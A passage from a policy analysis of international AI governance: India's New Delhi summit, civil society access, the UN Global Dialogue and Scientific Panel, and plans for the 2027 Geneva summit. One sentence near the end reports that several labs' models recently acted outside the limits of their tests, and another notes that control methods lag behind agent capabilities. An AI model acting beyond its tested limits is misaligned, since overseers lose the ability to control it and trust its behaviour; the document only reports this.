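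Critics think India mainly represented its own industry at the New Delhi summit. DGA Group reports investment pledges of $110 billion from Reliance and $100 billion from the Adani Group, two Indian conglomerates. Rafael Zanatta, who directs Data Privacy Brasil and attended the summit, told Dias that Modi had spent the previous year accelerating an industrial policy covering minerals, chips, data centres and training that was "very much aligned with what the US wants". 9DASHLINE's *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* contrasts India's approach with that of Brazil, which asks for rights-based rules and clearer obligations for big technology companies.

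Like India, France and Brazil promoted their national industries. France had used its own summit to attract investment. Brazil's president, Lula, gave a speech attacking the concentration of digital power, then met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and discussed his own plans to attract investment in data centres.

India's agenda probably served other developing countries reasonably well on language and affordability, where their interests largely coincided with its own. Their interests diverged on investment and the role of the UN. The largest investment pledges were for India itself, and a data centre in Gujarat does not directly benefit Malawi. Brazil wanted the UN to have a leading role, but India ran the negotiations on a text that did not give it one. India may have left the UN out to win American support rather than to help its own companies, but either way Brazil did not get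 what it wanted.

India can credibly speak as a developing country, and as host it shifted the discussion towards matters that earlier hosts had treated as secondary. It has much less right to speak for other developing countries, as it claimed to do, because they had no way to instruct or correct it.

### Civil society, academics and companies

Bletchley admitted a few selected academic and civil society bodies, and the Paris preparations gave such groups a more formal role. Singh and Verdier, the two co-chairs of the Paris working group, report in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that its members were 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations, and that it met for seven months. Civil society organisations held about a fifth of the seats, more than the companies did.

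The group's task was to map the field of AI governance, not to write the summit's statement. It also reviewed existing initiatives, using reports from the organisations that ran them. The review's rapporteurs felt they had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to check those reports, so they did not publish the review and left it to the group's members, the organisations concerned and officials working on the UN's Global Digital Compact. The co-chairs announced their own view on whether AI needs a designed system of governance, while admitting that the group had not properly debated the question.

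The sentence about a "mapping" in the text that EU governments approved is the clearest trace of those seven months. It records that the work took place but includes none of its conclusions. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, academics and human rights groups, says that the impact of the Paris working groups varied and that access to the main summit was restricted.

New Delhi offered many more ways to take part. Digital India's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Chennai* describes the working groups as bringing together governments, international organisations and experts. There were five expert engagement groups as well, according to Organiser. The government also accredited events run by other organisations. DGA Group counted more than 500 sessions during the summit week.

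Some of that participation depended on money and effort from outside the Indian government. The Global Network Initiative and an Indian university centre brought close to 50 academics and civil society leaders from developing countries to New Delhi, according to the initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026). Sarkar reports that their two-day programme had more than 21 sessions and about 120 speakers. But it took place on 16 and 17 February, when the declaration had been nearly final for a week. Komaitis and Hickock's workshop in Geneva, also officially recognised, was in December, early enough for India to use what people said there, but there is no public sign that it did.

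Data Privacy Brasil says no structured mechanism ensured that civil society's contributions would inform the negotiated text. The Global South Alliance, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, had asked for a more institutional role in a letter before the summit, but the organisers did not adopt its recommendations.

According to the Global Network Initiative, the organisers did not allow civil society to attend on 19 February, when Modi spoke to heads of state and technology executives. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, was glad this summit was not invitation-only, but saw a paradox in excluding civil society from the main discussions on the day the executives came. She said this on a panel held in a distant room, in the last session of the last day.

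Entry was apparently restricted that day for security, a real concern with so many heads of government present. But security is a better reason for searching and checking individuals than for excluding a whole category of people, many of whom the organisers had already accredited. Lack of space does not explain the exclusion either, since some of the executives spoke to a hall that was more than half empty.

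The declaration was already finished, so the exclusion probably made no difference to it, and the executives cannot have changed it that day. They did gain time with heads of government, as Pichai did with Lula. Apar Gupta, an Indian digital rights advocate whom Dias quotes, argues that the format "grants multinational corporations parity with sovereign governments". That describes the access fairly well but overstates the formal position, because companies, unlike governments, did not endorse the declaration.

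It is harder to establish whether companies shaped the wording. The phrase "industry-led voluntary measures" was already in the draft of 10 February, but nobody has published a draft or comment showing that a company asked for it. The American government could have asked for it without prompting from companies.

The Global Network Initiative concludes that India did make space for civil society, but that the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted". A host can change terms it has granted without anyone else's agreement. If a campaign group had negotiated a right to comment on drafts and attend the leaders' session, it could point to a broken agreement when the host shut it out. The groups in New Delhi had only the host's permission, so they had nothing to appeal to when the host withdrew it for a day. To some extent the same is true of governments, since Brazil had no right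 to have its proposals included in the text or to be told why India had left them out.

Needing permission to attend may also have discouraged criticism. Data Privacy Brasil's *From Participation to Agenda-Setting* reports that some organisations hesitated to publish open letters in case it affected their visas or access to international meetings. It does not specify how many, or whether any government punished a critic in this way. But if even a few kept quiet, anyone who took the absence of public complaints as approval would overestimate the summits' sociological legitimacy.

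### How could future summits share control?

Most of the proposed reforms would reduce the host's discretion. The Global Network Initiative finds that the series lacks a governing framework, a secretariat and a transparent way of selecting hosts. Participants learned only in New Delhi that Switzerland would host the next summit, so groups elsewhere had little chance to plan or raise funds. A permanent secretariat could keep a calendar, a contact list and a record of earlier promises, which now pass from one government to another informally, if at all.

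Selecting hosts openly would be harder, because the series has no members who could vote. Governments that had endorsed an earlier text could vote instead, but the right to vote would then depend on lists of endorsers that grew without a plan. Publishing the candidates and the reasons for the choice would be a simpler start.

The Global Network Initiative also wants a way to track whether participants keep their promises from one summit to the next, and *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, asks for measurable indicators. Tracking would make endorsement more informative, because governments that did not intend to act would risk public embarrassment and fewer of them would sign. A host that wants a long list of signatories may therefore not welcome it. The promises would also have to become more specific first, since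 a promise to take note of something cannot be measured.

Travel support would help with the more basic problem of attending at all. Alanoca and Okolo point out that Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities and visas are another barrier. They ask for meaningful support for those who need it most, dates that work for people from different regions, and a role for civil society in designing the agenda. The Global Network Initiative acknowledges that paying only for flights would bring more people to the summit without giving them more influence.

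Data Privacy Brasil's proposal addresses the question of influence most directly. It draws on NetMundial, a 2014 meeting on internet governance, and its successor ten years later. Organisers would open a consultation while the agenda was still undecided, then document who had contributed, which ideas they had accepted or rejected and why, and any dissent. This would cost little compared with a summit, and it would show whether the United States, Britain or India itself had removed "safety" from the name of the commons. The host could publish the record after the summit, since negotiators might bargain less frankly if every comment became public at once.

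### Should governments decide on their own?

One reply to these demands is that governments should decide because they are accountable to voters. Voters can remove a minister who endorses a bad text, but not the director of a non-governmental organisation, who may answer mainly to its funders.

Görgen makes a related case from the experience of developing countries. States negotiate with each other as formal equals and can agree on binding rules. When companies and civil society join them, Görgen argues, influence depends more on money and technology than on any democratic mandate. The example is ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names. In Görgen's view, companies captured the process there and civil society became a "decorative layer". On this view, AI would be worse because so few participants can afford to build large models, and opening the summits further could leave a country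 like Brazil with less influence than it has now.

The argument is a good reason not to give companies or campaign groups a vote on what governments endorse, but it is a weaker defence of how the summits work now. About a third of the countries on the New Delhi list are autocracies by V-Dem's classification, and their people have few ways to hold their governments to account. Even in democracies, accountability depends on people knowing what their government did, and the British government never said publicly which words it disliked in the Paris text.

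The EU's procedure shows that governments can do better without giving up control. Austria's parliament received the Council of the EU's note on the New Delhi text on 13 February, six days before the leaders met, so its members had a chance to question their ministers in time. The document was restricted, and six days is not long. If a host published its draft a month ahead, every parliament would have that chance, and unions, researchers and campaign groups could comment too, while governments would still decide what to sign.

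## Do talks open to every UN member have a stronger claim?

The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every member state. Governments agreed to create it in September 2024, along with an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, as part of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. The UN General Assembly adopted their rules by consensus in August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Both bodies cover only non-military AI.

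The Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends a list after an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees are ineligible, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that there were more than 2,600 candidates and that the Assembly approved the final 40 by 117 votes to two. The limit on nationality stops American researchers from dominating the Panel, but may also leave it with less expertise, since so many frontier-model researchers work in the United States.

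The Dialogue differs from the summits mainly in who controls it.

| | UN Global Dialogue | AI summits |
|---|---|---|
| Which governments may come | All 193 UN members | Those the host invites |
| Who picks the topics | Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country | The host |
| Who writes the outcome | The co-chairs; governments are also to agree "common understandings" from 2027 | The host leads the drafting |
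| Outcome so far | A summary that no government signed | Four closing texts with lists of endorsers |
| Next meeting | New York, 3–4 May 2027 | Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 |

Companies, academics and civil society may also take part, but Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* notes that they must register for each session. The UN therefore still has a say over who attends from outside government.

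### What happened at the first Dialogue?

The first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. Later official figures are lower. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counts delegations from 163 countries, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. The early figures may include people who registered but did not attend.

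Even the lower count is well above the 118 or so countries that took part in New Delhi. The four summit lists cover 97 UN members, so even if all of them went to the Dialogue in Geneva, more than 60 of the 163 countries there had never endorsed a summit text.

Pakistan, the most populous country missing from all four lists, was one of them. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript of the second day, records Pakistan's technology minister defining inclusion as "a voice in writing the rules". Zimbabwe's minister said that for the first time every nation had "an equal seat at the table".

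The Geneva talks, however, produced no rules, only a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They released the 18-page document on 8 September. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence" in four areas: AI's promise for development, the divides in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. Since no government endorsed the summary, it is weaker evidence of consent than even the New Delhi list.

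The co-chairs may also have overstated the agreement on human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, compares the statements that delegations submitted. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, but Türkiye, Japan, and the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights in their statements. That doesn't mean they oppose a human rights-based approach, and Japan had endorsed a summit text that refers to human rights law. Still, *Dialogue as Governance* concludes that such an approach divides governments, and that wider access to AI was the theme most likely to lead to commitments.

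### What did the United States and China want from it?

The United States took part at a low level. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, told the plenary that voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security agile enough to keep up. She hoped that spreading American AI would create opportunities for bilateral diplomacy, and she proposed nothing for the UN to do. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, write of the "absence of the United States". The country did attend, but the phrase fairly reflects its lack of interest in the process.

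The American government prefers groups whose members it can choose. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that a senior State Department official rejected a global framework two weeks before the Dialogue and urged partnerships among free-market economies. The official was speaking in Washington at a meeting of Pax Silica, a supply-chain initiative. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten new partners joined Pax Silica at that meeting, bringing it to 24 signatories.

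The UN resolution that created the Dialogue passed without a vote in August 2025, so the United States did not block it, yet six months later Michael Kratsios was criticising the Dialogue in New Delhi. A government can let a resolution through about as easily as it can sign a summit declaration, so consensus at the UN is similarly weak evidence of support.

China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called for the UN to remain the "main channel" and to focus on helping countries build capacity. He also said that countries should be free to choose AI products without being forced to take sides, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). That remark was presumably aimed at Washington. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), from China's own AI conference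 in Shanghai later that month, also supports the Dialogue and the Panel.

China gives up very little by supporting a forum that cannot inspect a Chinese laboratory, and its support makes the United States look isolated. Meanwhile, China is building its own group of countries. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. Experts at a discussion organised by Tanner's team noted that none of the signatories was Western and few were African.

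### Did civil society have more influence?

Civil society had more ways to contribute to the Dialogue than to the summits. Tanner and colleagues report that six months of consultations drew over 1,500 written submissions. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to Aneja and Gupta. The organisers asked contributors how to run the Dialogue as well as what it should discuss. By contrast, the workshops and side events in New Delhi had no visible way to influence the declaration.

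The consultations also showed that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. People who write to a UN consultation are unusual, so their views shouldn't be treated as a poll of the public. But the submissions are a reason to doubt that governments' priorities match those of everyone they represent, even when nearly every government takes part.

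Aneja and Gupta doubt that more consultation will achieve much, because many of the harms are already well documented and the UN has no authority to turn the talks into enforceable commitments. They also recommend formal ways for evidence from civil society and affected communities to shape the Dialogue's priorities and findings, since senior officials still largely set the terms. Several civil society coalitions made more practical requests in a joint report, which CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* summarises. They asked for help with visas, confirmation of speakers at least two weeks ahead, and a way to contribute for people who could not get a turn to speak. Campaigners had much the same problems with the summits. Inviting every state does not cover anyone's travel costs, and the resolution only encourages donors to help with them.

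### The case for clubs

An invited group can move faster than the full UN membership. Britain published the Bletchley Declaration about five months after announcing the summit. The UN took almost 22 months to get from the Compact to the Dialogue's first session, and governments will not agree a text there before 2027. In the meantime, the Paris and New Delhi summits both published declarations, but these contain less about dangerous models than the earlier summits' texts, so the extra speed achieved little.

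Supporters of clubs also point to their expertise, but the UN has done better on this than one might expect. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, co-chair the Panel. In its preliminary report, the Panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. It also warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. So a body with members from all five UN regions was willing to write about frontier risks that the governments in New Delhi had left out. The Panel declined to recommend policies because its co-chairs thought that would politicise the evidence.

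Testing models is a different task from describing their risks, and the UN has no testing body comparable to the institutes that grew out of the inner group at Bletchley and Seoul. Much of the access to models comes through agreements between one government body and one company. Tanner and colleagues note that the American institute has such testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. A company is unlikely to show an unreleased model to 193 governments, for commercial and security reasons.

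The best argument for clubs is that the powerful attend. France got the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers to lunch with the G7 leaders in June 2026, three weeks before the United States sent an adviser to the Dialogue. The G7 leaders then agreed on protections for children, such as designing AI systems to suit a user's age. Child protection was also the theme that stood out in the UN summary, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The G7 leaders were more specific, but participants at both meetings agreed most clearly on child protection, which hardly any government would oppose.

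Attendance also doesn't guarantee cooperation, as Vice President Vance's speech in Paris showed. The smallest useful group would be the United States and China. Before Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) advised expecting little progress on AI, even though models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese laboratory Moonshot had all recently acted outside the limits of their tests. If the two governments can't agree, a larger meeting is unlikely to produce an agreement between them, though it might put some pressure on both.

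### The case for a universal body

The UN's clearest advantage is that every member has equal standing. A government such as Zimbabwe's or Pakistan's does not depend on a host's goodwill to be heard, and it does not have to guess which criterion for an invitation it failed to meet. This matters most for the 118 countries that, according to the UN's advisers, were in none of the main earlier initiatives. At the first Dialogue, though, equal standing meant an equal right to make a short statement. A legal commentary on EJIL: Talk! remarks that dialogues are "not concurrent monologues", but the transcript is largely a series of ministers describing their national strategies.

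The second Dialogue will be a better test, because its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree common understandings on priorities. The Center on International Cooperation argues that the inclusiveness that gives the UN its legitimacy also makes it harder to get beyond the lowest common denominator. A summit host can publish a text without the governments that dislike it. The UN could in principle do the same by vote, as the Assembly did when it appointed the Panel without consensus. But a text on frontier AI passed over US objections would lack US support, as the Paris statement does.

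The second advantage of the Dialogue is that no host can exclude a UN member, whereas Britain could keep Russia away from Bletchley without giving a reason. Whether this makes the Dialogue more legitimate depends on the standard. On Buchanan and Keohane's account, admitting more autocracies adds nothing to democratic consent. The Dialogue's public rules do count in its favour, because outsiders can check whether the UN followed them. People outside government have weaker protection against exclusion, because they need a visa from the host country, which in 2027 will be the United States.

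The UN Dialogue's advantage in continuity is more doubtful. The UN has published rules and fixed the next dates, and in October 2026 the Assembly's president named the 2027 co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. No summit host has publicly set out that much structure. But the resolution sets locations for only two sessions and provides no new money for a secretariat, and whether the Dialogue continues depends on a review in the Assembly's 2027–28 session. The summits have met four times without a mandate.

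The Dialogue therefore has the stronger claim to represent what the world's governments want from AI, especially on access, because poor countries know their needs better than any host does. It has no such advantage in deciding whether a particular model is safe to release. It would be sensible to leave testing to small groups and require them to explain their methods and general findings to the Dialogue, where other states could challenge them. No government has agreed to this yet.

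### What follows from New Delhi's silence on the UN?

The Paris signatories had promised to start the Dialogue and the Panel. The Assembly had created both by the time of the New Delhi summit, but the summit's declaration mentions neither, which its critics complain about.

The omission doesn't mean that the endorsers abandoned the UN process. The resolution still stands, and at the Dialogue India's minister of state for external affairs called the UN the foremost platform for forging global consensus. The omission still matters in practice because the governments in New Delhi agreed on no way for their voluntary projects, such as the Trusted AI Commons, to report to a forum that includes the countries missing from their list.

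The Indian minister also told the Dialogue that the New Delhi summit had reflected the principles of human oversight, human rights and preventing misuse. Speakers at the summit may well have raised all three, but the declaration contains none of them. A delegate who had read only the speech would have been misled about what 90 countries had endorsed.

### The Geneva summit of 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its minister Albert Rösti announced the dates at the Dialogue, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The government's two priorities are to use AI for innovation, well-being and social progress, and to develop and use it responsibly. La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports that Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will carry out the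 plans.

The summit should cost nearly six million Swiss francs. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) calls this a rather small budget, but Rösti expects the summit to succeed. The government says sponsors will have no influence, which is a useful promise if it also publishes who they are and what they paid. With so little money, the government will probably struggle to bring many participants from poor countries to an expensive city.

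Switzerland has not announced how it will choose its guests. It does want participation by everyone, including developing countries, to be one of the summit's subjects, and in October its president called India a key partner for the event, according to the Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). Speaking at the Dialogue on behalf of about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, Rösti asked for genuinely multistakeholder processes, a standard that others can also apply to his own government, and said the UN should lead by example.

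The summit has no announced formal link to the UN, although Rösti wants to connect norm-setting more closely with science and practical uses. The second Dialogue ends seven weeks before the summit opens, so Switzerland could easily present any common understandings from New York, and the Panel's next report, to the leaders in Geneva.

Who will host the later summits is less certain. An earlier announcement gave the United Arab Emirates a role in 2027 and 2028, but La Télé's reports on the Swiss plans do not mention one, and no one seems to have publicly confirmed it since.
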